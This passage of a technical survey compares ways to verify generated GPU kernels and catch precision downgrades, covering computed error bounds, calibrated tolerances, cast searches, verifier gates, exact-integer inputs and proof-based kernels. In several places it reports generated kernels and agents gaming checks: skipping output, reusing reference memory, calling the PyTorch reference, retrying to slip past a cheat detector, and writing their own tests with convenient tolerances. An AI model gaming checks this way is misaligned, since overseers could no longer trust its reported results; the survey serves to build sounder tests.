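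Tensor cores may truncate, and truncation errors need not cancel, so the tool puts them into the fixed part D. For a sum of K products it allows

(K + 2⌈K/b⌉) × 2u × (sum of absolute products)

where b is the number of products that the hardware adds in one block. Shi measured b = 16 on an RTX PRO 6000 and b = 8 on an A100. If a tensor core computed the mean-zero dot product with 4,096 terms, this part alone would come to about 1.4 on the RTX PRO 6000. That is more than twice the classical worst-case bound. For long matrix multiplications on tensor cores, a bound that covers every correct kernel can therefore be very loose again.

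### Which faults numoracle detects

Shi tested the tool on 13 Triton operators from three open-source libraries, Liger-Kernel, Unsloth and vLLM. The main test used mutants, which are copies of a kernel with one deliberate fault each. Shi excluded mutants that crashed or never changed the output, which left 124. A check detects a mutant if it rejects the mutant and accepts the correct kernel on the same input.

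The set suits a study of precision downgrades. Of the mutants, 63 remove a conversion to FP32, add a rounding step, keep a less precise running total, or apply a constant in low precision. Another 17 truncate the output instead of rounding it. The remaining 44 misplace a small constant or shift a loop bound by one.

| Check | Mutants detected | Correct runs rejected |
|---|---|---|
| numoracle | 116 of 124 | 0% |
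| aiter formula with f = 1 | 83 | 18% |
| The libraries' own tolerances | 77 | 8% |
| atol and rtol of 10⁻² | 76 | 6% |
| PyTorch's assert_close defaults | 59 | 34% |

The percentages pool the runs on all three libraries, but results differ widely between libraries. For example, the aiter formula rejected 3% of the correct Liger runs and 97% of the correct vLLM runs. All the fixed rules compared the kernel's output with PyTorch's output in the same low precision, so errors in the reference contributed to their wrong results. Shi also compared numoracle with 400 tuned tolerances, and none detected as many faults with as few false rejections.

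On each of two GPUs, numoracle rejected none of the 33,960 runs of correct code in the main tests. Of these, 30,000 were runs of modified kernels that should behave identically, such as ones with a different block size or summation order. This is strong evidence that the bounds leave enough room for legitimate changes on these operators. It doesn't confirm the false-rejection rate of one in a million, because the runs share kernels and inputs.

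The tool missed eight mutants:

- Three put the small constant ε in the wrong place when dividing by the square root of a mean square plus ε. The change was too small to matter on ordinary rows. On rows whose mean square or variance was close to ε, the tool detected every case.
- One rounded a loss an extra time, and the result stayed within the allowance.
- One was more accurate than the original kernel.
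- Three in vLLM had a largest error no bigger than that of the correct kernel.

These misses show a limit of any check on a single output. If a faulty kernel returns a value that some correct kernel could also return, a check that accepts all correct outputs must accept it. Only testing a different input or checking more of the intermediate results can expose the fault.

The tool flagged 85% of the runs of Liger mutants in BF16 and 83% in FP16, but only 43% in FP32, about the same as assert_close. For speed rewards on FP32 tasks, the FP32 rate matters more than the total. Shi attributes the lower rate in FP32 to the allowances for library functions, which are much larger than FP32's rounding errors. A kernel that uses Triton's fast exponential needs such an allowance, but the allowance also hides small faults elsewhere in the kernel.

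The tests also provide little evidence about the most common downgrade in generated code, casting the inputs of a matrix multiplication to FP16. Most of the 13 operators are normalisations, activations, rotary embeddings and losses. Matrix products occur only inside vLLM's two kernels for Mamba2, a sequence model. The calculation for 4,096 terms suggests that numoracle would detect this cast in a large output with mean-zero inputs, but not reliably in a small output or with positive inputs.

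Real bugs gave similar results. Of nine historical cases across the three libraries, numoracle detected the eight that were accuracy faults and never rejected the corrected code. The ninth, the GEGLU change, didn't repair an accuracy fault. The case closest to a precision downgrade is the old Liger kernel that kept the result of a linear layer in the input format. On the RTX PRO 6000, numoracle detected this fault on 128 of 200 inputs, about twice as many as the tuned tolerance with an FP64 reference. On the A100, where the smaller block size makes the bound wider, it detected the fault on only 86.

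### Assumptions, inconclusive results and cost

numoracle's guarantee depends on the precision plan being right and on several assumptions about the arithmetic. The tool has a fixed-input mode that drops the assumption that rounding errors have mean zero and uses worst-case totals throughout. For a plain FP32 sum this brings back the loose bound of 0.64. For multiplications in 8-bit and 4-bit formats the bounds become 2.2 to 2.8 times as wide, and for a cross-entropy loss 4.4 times. On the Liger and Unsloth mutants the detection rate per run fell by only about four percentage points, because the final rounding of the output accounts for most of the bound there.

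The hardware must also be as accurate as stated in the plan. A calibration run checks this by testing each library function on about four million inputs. It takes under a minute and has to be repeated for every new GPU or compiler version. It can find violations but can't rule them out. In one stress test on the A100, with one large product and many tiny ones, the error reached 1.97 times the limit in an earlier version of the tool, so Shi had to loosen the rule for tensor cores.

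The tool reports a result as inconclusive if the possible error of a value extends beyond the format's range or into a division by zero. In tests with unusual inputs, this happened on 634 of 17,016 calls on each GPU, or 3.7%. All of them were FP16 activations with outputs close to the largest FP16 number. Shi counts such results as neither detections nor false alarms, but whoever designs a speed reward has to decide how to score them. Because the bounds depend only on the reference and the input, not on the kernel under test, the tester can find most of these inputs in advance and replace them, so that an inconclusive result never has to count as a pass.

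For kernels of ordinary size, checking all outputs typically took about 80 times as long as running the kernel, but still only milliseconds. The A100 was about three times slower than the RTX PRO 6000. The Mamba2 reference needed 145 lines, including helper functions, far more than the references for the Liger kernels.

Memory limits the method on large tasks. The tool stores four FP64 numbers for each element, which take 32 bytes, compared with 4 bytes for an FP32 value. KernelBench's long softmax has 1.6 billion elements, so a single tensor would take more than 50 gigabytes. Since each row of a softmax depends only on its own inputs, the tester can run the kernel on the full tensor and derive bounds for a random sample of rows.

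## Setting a tolerance from runs of correct code

To calculate an error bound, the tester needs a precision plan and a model of the arithmetic. A simpler method is to run trusted code, record how far its output is from a more precise reference, and set the tolerance a little above those errors. This takes no analysis and includes the effects of the hardware, but the tolerance reflects only the inputs, shapes and kernels in those runs.

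### Sarkar's percentile rule

Sarkar's *Operator-Aware Mixed-Precision Tolerance Calibration for Tensor Kernels*, from July 2026, sets one limit for each operation and number format:

1. Run a correct kernel on many test inputs, compare each output with an FP64 reference, and record the largest absolute error of each run.
2. Take the 95th percentile of these errors, the value that only 5% of the runs exceed.
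3. Multiply it by 1.5 and use the result as atol for every kernel that performs the operation in that format.

For FP32 matrix multiplication, the 95th percentile was about 0.0006, so the limit is about 0.0009. Sarkar had previously set the limit by hand at 0.05.

| Operation | Format | Hand-picked atol | Calibrated atol | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attention | FP16 | 0.05 | 0.000023 | 2,184 |
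| tanh | FP16 | 0.05 | 0.000046 | 1,092 |
| Matrix multiplication | FP32 | 0.05 | 0.00092 | 55 |
| Layer normalisation | FP32 | 0.0001 | 0.000014 | 7 |

The FP16 limits work only with the comparison method used to calibrate them. Sarkar presumably rounded the FP64 reference to FP16 before comparing. Storing a tanh value between 0.5 and 1 in FP16 can change it by up to 0.00024, five times the calibrated limit, so the limit would reject correct kernels for their final rounding alone if the reference were left unrounded.

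The data come from 8,076 tests of Sarkar's corpus of small kernels, all on one model of GPU. Seven of the faulty kernels have a correct counterpart. Out of 2,467 runs of these seven, the hand-picked limits flagged 1,805, or 73.2%, and the calibrated limits flagged 2,034, or 82.4%. The calibrated limits also flagged 20 of 1,882 correct runs (1.1%), whereas the hand-picked ones had flagged none.

Most of the gain came from softmax kernels that mishandle the end of a row. Detection of one of them rose from 28% to 66% in FP16 but stayed at 61% in FP32. Detection of a GELU kernel that is wrong almost everywhere stayed at 96%. The corpus consists mainly of mistakes like these, so the experiment provides little evidence about precision downgrades.

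The 1.1% is also too low for new inputs, because Sarkar measured it on the same runs that set the limits. Shi repeated the procedure on Liger-Kernel, Unsloth and vLLM, with separate runs for calibration and testing, and the limits rejected 32%, 31% and 41% of correct runs. When Shi calibrated on the test runs themselves, the rates fell to between 2% and 5%, close to Sarkar's figure.

### A limit for each stage

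*MKEvolve* (Yoo, Saha and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that splits a neural network into stages and writes a kernel for each. Since each stage is a separate program, a tester can check its output before the next stage amplifies, hides or mixes up the errors. In one experiment, the researchers ran correct code 20 times and set each stage's error limit to the largest error plus three standard deviations.

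They injected five faults into an attention block and six into a feed-forward block, and tested each fault on 20 inputs. They compared the stage limits with a check that applied the best fixed tolerance they had tried to the final output alone. In BF16, they struggled to find a good fixed tolerance. On the feed-forward block, a tolerance of 10⁻² rejected every correct run, while 10⁻¹ accepted every correct run but missed two of the six faults on every input.

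| Block | Format | Detected at the final output | Detected at any stage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attention | FP32 | 80 of 100 | 81 of 100 |
| Attention | BF16 | 60 of 100 | 72 of 100 |
| Feed-forward | FP32 | 120 of 120 | 120 of 120 |
| Feed-forward | BF16 | 65 of 120 | 100 of 120 |

The stage limits rejected one of 20 correct runs of the FP32 feed-forward block, and neither method rejected any other correct run.

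This comparison changes two things at once, because the stage limits are calibrated and the final limit is a round number. Yoo and colleagues also report the smallest error of each faulty version minus the largest error of the correct one. If the difference is positive, some tolerance can separate them. These figures show where the 35 extra detections on the BF16 feed-forward block came from:

- Twenty came from a cheap approximation of GELU. The difference was −0.0022 at the final output and +0.016 directly after the GELU, so only a check on the stage could detect this fault reliably.
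- Fifteen came from a faulty layer normalisation. The difference was already +0.059 at the final output, so a calibrated limit there would have detected it too.

One fault in each block is a precision downgrade, in which a matrix multiplication accumulates in BF16 instead of FP32. Both methods detected this fault every time in the FP32 blocks but never in the BF16 blocks.

The result for BF16 may not apply to real kernels. In the FP32 attention block, the injected BF16 fault produced a difference of 0.063 at the stage where it occurs. That is also the largest error from rounding one number between 16 and 32 to BF16. The fault therefore probably rounded the finished sum once, as any correct BF16 kernel does when it stores its result. A kernel that kept its running total in BF16 would round after every addition and should be easier to detect.

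Stage limits also require the tester to be able to read the intermediate results. A fused kernel keeps these in registers instead of writing them to memory, and a speed reward encourages fusion. The tester can check the stages of a fused kernel only by changing its code or requiring an unfused version, which may not contain the same fault. In their main experiments, Yoo and colleagues used KernelBench's ordinary tolerance of 10⁻⁴ for both the stages and the whole computation.

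### Twice the error of a trusted implementation

A tester can run trusted code on the same input as the candidate instead of storing a limit from earlier runs. FlashAttention's tests require its largest error to be at most twice that of a baseline PyTorch implementation. The tests cover different head dimensions, formats and sequence lengths, with and without a causal mask.

If k is the candidate's output, t the trusted implementation's output and v a more precise reference, the rule is

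largest |k − v| ≤ c × largest |t − v|

with c = 2. *MetaKernelBench* uses a factor of 3, and one of the checks that Poddar and colleagues use allows 10. If larger inputs increase the trusted implementation's error, the limit rises with it.

The earlier example of a 4096 × 4096 output with 4,096-term sums shows how a tolerance set this way exposes a downgrade. The task requires FP32, the trusted kernel adds from left to right in FP32, and the candidate rounds its inputs to FP16. The figures are again calculated directly, assuming that rounding errors are independent.

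| Inputs | Largest error, trusted kernel | Limit with c = 2 | Largest error, FP16 candidate | Verdict | Verdict at 10⁻⁴ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard normal | 0.001 | 0.002 | 0.1 | fails | fails |
| Uniform, 0 to 1 | 0.005 | 0.009 | 0.03 | fails | passes |

With uniform inputs, the new limit is about 11 times tighter than the ordinary FP32 allowance, and it detects the downgrade that the probabilistic bound of 0.035 misses.

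The advantage disappears for long sums of positive numbers, because the error of left-to-right addition then grows with n^1.5 for n terms, while the error from rounding the inputs grows only with √n. For KernelBench's sums of 131,072 terms, the typical errors are about 0.15 for the trusted FP32 kernel and 0.03 for rounding the inputs to FP16. A limit on the largest error loose enough to accept the FP32 kernel will also accept an FP16 candidate that adds in a more accurate order. With mean-zero inputs, the FP16 error is still about 50 times larger than the FP32 error, so the rule works.

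A more accurate trusted kernel gives a tighter limit but can cause false rejections. If the trusted kernel adds the 4,096 uniform products in pairs, its largest error is about 0.0002 and the limit is 0.0004. A left-to-right FP32 kernel, with an error of up to 0.005, would fail even if the contract allows any order of summation. The tester should therefore run several permitted kernels and base the limit on the least accurate acceptable one.

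The trusted kernel must also satisfy the contract. If PyTorch runs the baseline in TF32, the baseline's error is about as large as the FP16 candidate's, so the candidate passes. An inaccurate baseline causes the same problem on a BF16 task. In Shi's RMSNorm example, PyTorch's gradient was 24% off on one element, so a tolerance of twice the baseline's error would allow the candidate to be 48% off there.

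Measured errors can also be too small to set a tolerance from. Yoo and colleagues compared FP32 matrix multiplications on a GPU with an FP32 reference on the CPU, and for matrices of size 64 and 128 every difference was exactly zero, presumably because both programs added in the same order. A limit based on those runs would be zero and would reject any kernel that adds in another order. An FP64 reference avoids this problem in most cases, and a small minimum limit, such as the one in *MetaKernelBench*, handles the remaining cases.

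Calibration from stored runs needs the same care about which kernels count as correct, because some generated kernels that passed an earlier, looser check may contain downgrades. A single TF32 kernel is enough to raise the limit to TF32's error if the rule uses the largest error, while under Sarkar's rule TF32 kernels would have to make up more than about 5% of the runs.

### The test of 400 tuned tolerances

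Shi tested whether careful tuning could match numoracle's calculated bounds. The tuning used ten sets of normally distributed inputs at one shape, as a developer might use before releasing a test. Shi then varied the method in several ways:

- one tolerance per operation, or one for each of its outputs;
- equal values for atol and rtol, or separate ones;
- PyTorch or FP64 as the reference;
- safety factors of 1, 2, 4, 8 and 16.

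This gave 400 configurations. For Liger-Kernel, Shi ran them on 53 faulty kernels and on correct kernels with several groups of inputs. One group consisted of nearly degenerate rows, whose mean square or variance is about as small as the constant ε that prevents division by zero.

| Method | Correct runs rejected | Faults detected, main inputs | Faults detected, degenerate rows |
|---|---|---|---|
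| Best tuned tolerance | at most 1% in every group | 31 of 53 | 16 of 22 |
| Best tuned tolerance | at most 10% in every group | 42 of 53 | 20 of 22 |
| numoracle | none | 50 of 53 | 22 of 22 |

The two detection figures in each row for tuned tolerances are separate maximums, so they may come from different configurations. Any configuration that detected 50 faults on the main inputs also rejected at least 12% of the correct runs on those inputs and 35% of those on degenerate rows. The gap between tuned tolerances and numoracle was smaller for the other libraries. With at most 1% false rejections, the best tuned tolerances detected 22 of 27 faults in Unsloth, where numoracle detected 25, and 36 of 44 in vLLM, where numoracle detected 41.

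The error of a correct kernel depends on the input, so a larger safety factor doesn't solve the problem. For the gradient of RMSNorm in BF16, with PyTorch as the reference, a tolerance of 0.00625 accepted every correct run on normal inputs. On nearly degenerate rows, the tolerance had to be 0.125, 20 times as large. RMSNorm divides by the square root of the sum of ε and the row's mean square. When both are 10⁻⁶, the divisor is about 0.0014, so an earlier error grows about 700-fold. The output grows too, so the relative tolerance covers part of the increase in error.

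The measurements by Yoo and colleagues show the same problem for matrix multiplication. The table gives the largest errors for 1024 × 1024 matrices.

| Standard deviation of the inputs | Correct FP32 | BF16 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.00000003 | 0.00006 |
| 1 | 0.00027 | 0.5 |
| 10 | 0.028 | 61 |

Suppose a tester calibrates the tolerance on inputs with standard deviation 1 and sets atol to 0.0004, with no relative term. When the input values are ten times as large, the correct FP32 kernel fails with an error 70 times the tolerance. When they are a hundredth as large, the BF16 kernel passes even though its error is about 2,000 times that of the FP32 kernel.

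In Shi's tests, even the tuned tolerances that had kept false rejections to 1% in every group failed on new kinds of input. They rejected 29% of correct runs when magnitudes ranged over six powers of ten, and 30% when every row had a large common offset. They rejected almost no correct runs on tiny inputs, but only because atol was larger than most errors.

These results matter less for a speed reward whose test inputs always come from the same distributions. Shi also set atol and rtol to the same value, the smallest that accepted every correct run on the main inputs, without using information about the faults. With PyTorch as the reference, this tolerance detected 47 of the 53 faults, three fewer than numoracle, but it rejected 51% of correct runs on degenerate rows. Calibration can therefore work well if the tester repeats it for every operation, format, shape and input distribution in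 the test set, using trusted kernels that add in different orders. The tester should then check the limits on new correct runs, because Shi tuned and tested this tolerance on the same runs.

### How limits loosen over time

Developers rarely recalibrate their tests this carefully. Shi searched the histories of 11 open-source kernel libraries, including FlashAttention, vLLM and Liger-Kernel, for changes to test tolerances. An automatic detector reported 125 commits that loosened a tolerance and 70 that tightened one, with 13 in both groups. A manual check of 40 reports of each kind confirmed 35 of the loosenings and 25 of the tightenings. Adjusting for these error rates gives about 2.5 loosenings for every tightening.

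Some tolerances were probably loosened for good reason, since strict defaults reject many correct kernels. But developers also have a stronger incentive to loosen tolerances than to tighten them. A false rejection stops their work, and raising the tolerance is the quickest fix. When a check accepts an incorrect kernel, no failure prompts anyone to lower the tolerance.

Among the current BF16 tests, 45% of the relative tolerances written as plain numbers are at least as loose as PyTorch's default of 0.016. Liger-Kernel's BF16 SwiGLU test is the extreme case, with an atol of 10,000. A test of vLLM's Mamba2 kernels used 0.5 for both atol and rtol in most of its settings. If the correct value is 1, those tolerances accept anything from 0 to 2.

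### The Mamba2 fault in vLLM

Mamba2 carries a state from each step of a sequence to the next. vLLM joins several users' sequences and cuts the result into chunks of fixed size, so a sequence can start in the middle of a chunk. In that case, one kernel used a wrong memory offset and corrupted the output if the sequence already had a state from earlier processing and the chunk was longer than one of the kernel's tiles.

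The test missed the fault. Its tolerance was loose, it compared only one output head and channel, and it didn't cover joined sequences in BF16. In August 2025, vLLM's developers corrected the offset, extended the test and tightened its tolerance to between 0.005 and 0.01.

Shi later ran the faulty kernel on suitable inputs and compared its whole output. Even with the old test's tolerance, this comparison detected the fault in 75 of 80 runs, so the missing coverage probably mattered more than the tolerance. In a set of 120 runs that included BF16, a tolerance of 10⁻² detected the fault in 75 runs, and numoracle detected it in all 120.

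The repair left a second fault in the same part of the code. When a sequence started inside one chunk and continued into the next, the kernel applied the wrong decay to the initial state. vLLM's developers fixed this in September 2025. On inputs with this layout, a tolerance of 10⁻² rejected the faulty kernel and accepted the corrected one in 51 of 90 runs, but rejected the corrected kernel in 35. numoracle rejected the faulty kernel in 83 runs and never rejected the corrected one.

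## Checks that do not depend on a tolerance

A precision downgrade passes a tolerance check, whether the tolerance is calculated or calibrated, if its error is small enough on the test inputs. Other checks use no tolerance. They search the code for forbidden operations, compare properties that must match exactly, or prove that two programs compute the same function. Each kind detects only certain faults, and many of these checks miss precision downgrades entirely.

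### Searching the code for casts

A static checker reads a kernel's code without running it. For an FP32 task, a tester can have it search for text that lowers the precision:

| Where | Text to search for |
|---|---|
| PyTorch | `.half()`, `.to(torch.float16)`, `.bfloat16()`, `torch.autocast` |
| Triton | `.to(tl.float16)`, `.to(tl.bfloat16)`, `input_precision="tf32"` |
| CUDA | `__float2half`, `__nv_bfloat16`, `wmma::precision::tf32` |
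| Global settings | `allow_tf32 = True`, `fp32_precision = "tf32"` |

Searching the code for casts to lower precision takes almost no time. The search doesn't depend on the test inputs, so it can find a cast even if its error is a thousand times smaller than the tolerance.

A match doesn't prove that the kernel breaks the rules. KernelBench's original rules allowed casts to FP16, and even a kernel that keeps nearly full precision may contain them. For example, the hi/lo decomposition that the Stanford group's search tried for its convolution splits each FP32 number into two FP16 numbers, so its code contains many casts. If the contract allows such techniques, a match should only send the kernel to a stricter numerical test or a human reader. Automatic rejection makes sense if the contract forbids every conversion.

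KernelBench, the benchmark by Ouyang and colleagues, has a static checker for cheating, and the Inspect Evals version runs this kind of check by default before scoring the code. A model whose kernel fails can try again up to a set limit, which gives it more chances to write code that the checker's patterns miss. *CodeChecker*, from another kernel-writing project, parses the Python code and requires that it define and launch a kernel, and that the `forward()` function call no PyTorch compute routines. These rules target two of the hacks that Scaling Intelligence Lab lists (calling a library instead of writing a kernel, and writing a kernel that never runs), but they don't restrict precision.

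A search for casts can't find downgrades that don't appear in the code's text, such as the default use of TF32 in PyTorch's convolutions and in the Triton kernels that Martínez and Sorensen tested. It also can't detect missing work, as in the softmax kernel that wrote only 0.3% of its output.

A tester can find some precision downgrades in the compiled code that are not visible in the source. NVIDIA's compilers translate kernels into PTX, a documented assembly language in which each matrix instruction names the formats of its operands. A `tl.dot` that uses TF32 therefore produces an instruction with `tf32` in its name. The tester also needs a list of every kernel that ran, because the matrix instructions in a library routine do not appear in the candidate's own PTX.

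### Twelve gates

Shah and Shrestha's verifier runs twelve tests, called gates, on a kernel's behavior. Each gate checks for one property they expect of a correct kernel. The last column of the table gives each gate's failure rate among the generated kernels in their audit to which it applied.

| Gate | Property | Numerical tolerance | Failed |
|---|---|---|---|
| CMP-01 | Correct values on random and extreme inputs | yes | 23.6% |
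| CMP-02 | Correct gradients | yes | not run |
| CMP-03 | Correct at other shapes | yes | 18.1% |
| ORD-01 | Reordering a sum stays within the 4ε√N rule | yes | 13.7% |
| ORD-02 | Identical bytes on five repeats | no | 4.9% |
| ORD-03 | Correct on an input that exposes a bad order of summation | yes | 5.3% |
| PRC-01 | Correct in FP32, FP16 and BF16 | yes | 11.3% |
| PRC-02 | FP32 running total for FP16 inputs | yes | 13.8% |
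| EXC-01 | NaNs and infinities in the same places as the reference | no | 34.2% |
| EXC-02 | Same treatment of numbers below the normal range | no | 9.3% |
| RES-01 | Output on the same device as the input | no | 1.8% |
| RES-02 | Compiled kernel fits the hardware's limits | no | not run |

PRC-02 is the gate that most directly targets precision downgrades, but it has a threshold of 0.02. A kernel with an FP16 running total exceeds this threshold only on sums of about 2,048 terms or more. PRC-02 also can't detect a kernel that casts FP32 inputs to FP16, because the inputs PRC-02 supplies are already in FP16.

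EXC-01 places NaNs and infinities at known positions in the input and compares the positions and signs of the non-finite outputs with the reference's. This avoids the problem in Sarkar's study, where the check flagged correct kernels for returning a NaN that the reference also returned. A common way to fail EXC-01 is to write ReLU with CUDA's `fmaxf(x, 0)`, which returns 0 when x is NaN, whereas PyTorch's ReLU returns NaN.

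Checks on hardware resource limits don't need a tolerance either. The 104.89× softmax kernel from Wafer requested more shared memory than the GPU has, so a gate like RES-02 could have rejected it without checking the output. A repeat test like ORD-02 might also have caught it, if the garbage it returned changed between runs.

Leftover memory can also make a kernel that does nothing look correct. The Scaling Intelligence Lab reports kernels that returned memory where the reference had just stored its own output. The remedy is to run the candidate before the reference. Martínez and Sorensen report that the developers of Kevin, a kernel-writing model, adopted this fix. A tester can also fill the free memory with NaNs before each run, so that any element the kernel fails to write stays NaN.

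### An audit of 2,638 accepted kernels

Shah and Shrestha ran ten of the gates on kernels from the public training data of *Dr. Kernel*, a project that uses reinforcement learning to train a model to write Triton kernels. They left out the gates for gradients and hardware limits because the data don't include what those gates need. Of the 8,920 examples, 3,134 perform operations such as matrix multiplication, softmax or normalisation. They excluded kernels with no recorded speedup, no floating-point inputs, or a compiler or toolchain failure, which left 2,638.

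The data do not record whether each kernel was judged correct, so Shah and Shrestha treat a recorded speedup as a sign that the project's own check had accepted the kernel. Their re-implementation of KernelBench's original check accepts 2,472 of the 2,638 kernels.

Of the 2,638 kernels, 1,639 (62.1%) had at least one violation, and 1,043 (39.5%) failed a test that involves no tolerance. The table shows these tests. A kernel can fail more than one.

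| Fault | Kernels |
|---|---|
| NaN or infinity missing or misplaced | 868 |
| Output differs between repeats | 126 |
| Kernel fails to run | 62 |
| Output memory reused on the next call | 25 |
| CUDA error during testing | 16 |
| At least one of these | 1,043 |

Without the test for NaN and infinity, the total falls from 1,043 to 229 (8.7%). Some of those 229 are debatable too. Shah and Shrestha acknowledge that some of the 62 failures to run look like toolchain problems. They also count a kernel as wrong if its output changes between runs, which is too strict if the contract allows any order of summation, since the order can then vary between runs. Without these two groups, 41 kernels (1.6%) remain, and their faults are harder to excuse. One is a matrix multiplication, with a recorded speedup of 4.04×, that returns the same memory on every call, so each new result overwrites the previous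 one.

The audit provides little evidence about precision downgrades. Rounding the inputs to TF32 gives the same bytes on every run and leaves NaNs in place, so a downgraded kernel can pass all the exact tests. PRC-02 comes closest to measuring downgrades, with 352 failures. The default use of TF32 in matrix multiplications probably doesn't explain the 62.1%, since removing that class of kernels only lowers it to 61.9%.

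### Does a kernel need to handle NaN?

Shah and Shrestha defend the 39.5% figure against the objection that people who write fast kernels may never have meant to support NaNs and infinities. They argue that the reference defines what a kernel must do. Each kernel is supposed to be a drop-in replacement for a particular PyTorch module, so if the module propagates a NaN and the kernel returns an ordinary number, the kernel has changed the operation.

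They also give a practical reason. When they trained a 1.1-billion-parameter model, a badly parametrised decay rate made the model's internal state grow until a NaN appeared near step 250, which revealed the mistake. A kernel that replaced the NaN with a number could have let training continue on corrupted values.

There is a good argument for requiring NaNs to match exactly in kernels used for training, but this requirement can also penalise legitimate optimizations. For example, a task may multiply two upper-triangular matrices and use an ordinary matrix multiplication as the reference. If an entry of the second matrix is infinite, the reference may multiply it by a zero below the diagonal of the first, which gives NaN. A kernel that skips those zeros returns a finite number. The two agree on finite inputs, and skipping the zeros is the point of a specialised kernel. The contract should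 therefore specify how to treat non-finite inputs, and the tester should report failures of this test separately from wrong values on finite inputs.

### Four defences of the result

Shah and Shrestha offer four pieces of evidence against another possible explanation for the high failure rates, that the verifier is too strict.

Seven kernels written by the two people who set the tolerances pass every applicable gate. The pair had used six of these kernels to set the tolerances, so only one is an independent test of them. All seven are useful for testing the exact gates, which have no thresholds to tune, though seven kernels by the same two people are a small sample.

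They also added errors of known size to correct outputs to find how large an error must be before each gate rejects the output. Every threshold lies above the error of a correct kernel and below the error they count as wrong. The margin is thin for ORD-03, where a real error is only 1.2 times the threshold.

The comparison with KernelBench used a re-implementation of its check. On 1,030 of the kernels, the benchmark's own code was also run, and its verdict matched the re-implementation's on 98.5%. This shows that the re-implementation is faithful, but not whether the verifier is right when it disagrees with KernelBench's check.

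For the fourth defence, Shah and Shrestha examined by hand 31 kernels that KernelBench's check accepted and the verifier rejected. They judged 16 to be broken, 8 to be wrong depending on the tolerance, and 7 to be out of scope. They chose the sample to cover every kind of failure, so its proportions don't apply to the whole set, but the 7 out-of-scope cases suggest that a fair number of the verifier's other rejections would also be discarded if examined by hand.

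KernelBench's check at 10⁻² accepts 1,487 kernels that the verifier rejects, and rejects only 14 that the verifier accepts. A check that applies the same test with a tighter limit rejects everything the looser one rejects and more, so the two disagree only on kernels that the looser check accepts and the tighter one rejects. This contradicts Shah and Shrestha's argument that a merely stricter check would disagree in both directions.

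Making KernelBench's tolerance a hundred times tighter, at 10⁻⁴ for FP32, removed only about 15% of its disagreement with the verifier. Its check still accepts 1,263 kernels that the verifier rejects, so most of the disagreement comes from differences in what the two checks test rather than from the tolerance.

The failure rate also depends on where the kernels come from. In a second audit, Shah and Shrestha tested 213 CUDA kernels from the AI CUDA Engineer archive. They excluded the precision gates, which the archive's FP32-only kernels fail by design, and 20.2% of the kernels still failed. Most of the failing kernels didn't work at other shapes, a limitation that a task may allow, and only one returned wrong values on the varied inputs.

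### Inputs that make the arithmetic exact

Comparing outputs bit for bit would detect precision downgrades without a tolerance, but it normally also rejects kernels that add in a different order. Some tests require an exact match anyway. For example, Wafer's *Introducing KernelArena* describes a benchmark of six kernels with 4-bit outputs that requires exact agreement with an existing library. For ordinary sums, a tester can keep the order of addition from affecting the result by choosing inputs for which FP32 arithmetic never rounds.

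One check for an FP32 matrix multiplication with 4,096-term sums fills the first matrix with random odd integers from 2,049 to 4,095 and the second with random entries of 1 and −1.

- **Full FP32.** FP32 can represent every whole number up to 16,777,216. No partial sum can exceed 4,096 × 4,095 = 16,773,120, whatever the order of addition. Every correct kernel therefore returns exactly the same whole numbers, and the check can require equality.
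- **Inputs rounded to FP16 or TF32.** Between 2,048 and 4,096 these formats contain only the even numbers, so rounding changes every entry of the first matrix by exactly 1. The errors in a sum have random signs and typically add up to about 64. They cancel to zero on only about 1.2% of the output elements, so a large output is certain to fail.
- **Hi/lo decomposition.** Two FP16 numbers can represent each entry exactly, for example 4,095 as 4,096 − 1. A kernel that uses this technique correctly passes.

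A second run with the roles of the matrices swapped detects a kernel that rounds only the other input. For longer sums, the tester can set most of the 1s and −1s to zero so that no more than 4,096 remain in each sum.

The same idea can test the running total on an FP16 task. If all inputs are integers from −15 to 15, a kernel that keeps its total in FP32 can add 4,096 products exactly and rounds only once, when it stores the result. The tester computes the exact sum, rounds it to FP16 and requires the kernel's output to match bit for bit. A kernel that keeps its total in FP16 rounds repeatedly and gets many elements wrong. For shorter sums, the tester can use larger integers.

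Large finite inputs provide another exact test for FP16. The number 100,000 is finite in FP32 but becomes infinite in FP16. In Shah and Shrestha's audit, an RMSNorm kernel returned NaN for inputs of 10⁶. Shah and Shrestha don't identify the cause, but it may be an internal FP16 value, since the squares of these inputs fit easily into FP32. TF32 and BF16 have the same range as FP32, so this test doesn't detect downgrades to them.

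Exact inputs work for sums, matrix multiplications and convolutions, but not for operations with exponentials or square roots. They also can't replace random inputs, because a kernel could detect whole numbers and switch to a slower, more accurate method. Timing the kernel on the same whole-number inputs would remove the benefit of switching.

### Machine-checked kernels

Martínez and Sorensen argue that no amount of testing is enough, because a kernel can behave correctly except when its input contains a hidden trigger value. They also found that KernelBench, at its current tolerance of 10⁻⁴, accepts softmax kernels with ordinary bugs. One skips half its output positions, one stores every value one place too far to the right, and one lacks a synchronisation step between threads. NVIDIA's Racecheck tool, which needs no tolerance, found the missing synchronisation. But it covers only on-chip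 shared memory, and it also reported races that may be false alarms in NVIDIA's own matrix multiplication kernels.

One alternative is to write kernels in Kuiper, where each program includes a specification and a proof that the code meets it. A computer checks the proof before translating the code into CUDA. Agents running Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Claude Opus 4.7, with a human reviewer, produced verified kernels for all 100 of KernelBench's single-operation tasks. These kernels are not yet competitive in speed with hand-tuned code.

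The proofs establish exact floating-point equality for operations such as ReLU and the maximum of a row. The number of such tasks is 14 in the paper's text but 22 in its appendix. For the rest, including every matrix multiplication, convolution and softmax, the specification requires only that the output *approximates* the result in real numbers, without an error bound. The left-to-right sum that KernelBench rejected and the compensated sum that it accepted both satisfy the same specification. A kernel that rounds its inputs to FP16 could presumably satisfy it too.

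A proof also depends on a specification that describes the intended operation, and on the proof checker, the translation to CUDA, the compiler and the hardware all working correctly. Kuiper has a command, `admit()`, that accepts a claim without proof, so Martínez and Sorensen scan every kernel for it. Their agents tried other shortcuts early on, with some calling the PyTorch reference instead of the verified kernel and others writing their own correctness tests with convenient tolerances.

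### Volta and the missing roundings

Kuiper requires a kernel written in its own language, but a tester who already has a CUDA or Triton kernel can use an equivalence checker instead. *Equivalence Checking of ML GPU Kernels* (Driscoll, Dubey and colleagues, 2025) presents Volta, which reads the PTX code of a reference kernel and a candidate. Volta runs both with symbols in place of input values, looks for races and deadlocks, and derives a formula for each output element. It then decides whether the two kernels' formulas for each element are equal for all real numbers.

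For a softmax of two numbers, a simple reference gives

e^x₀ / (e^x₀ + e^x₁)

and a kernel that first subtracts the maximum M gives

e^(x₀−M) / (e^(x₀−M) + e^(x₁−M))

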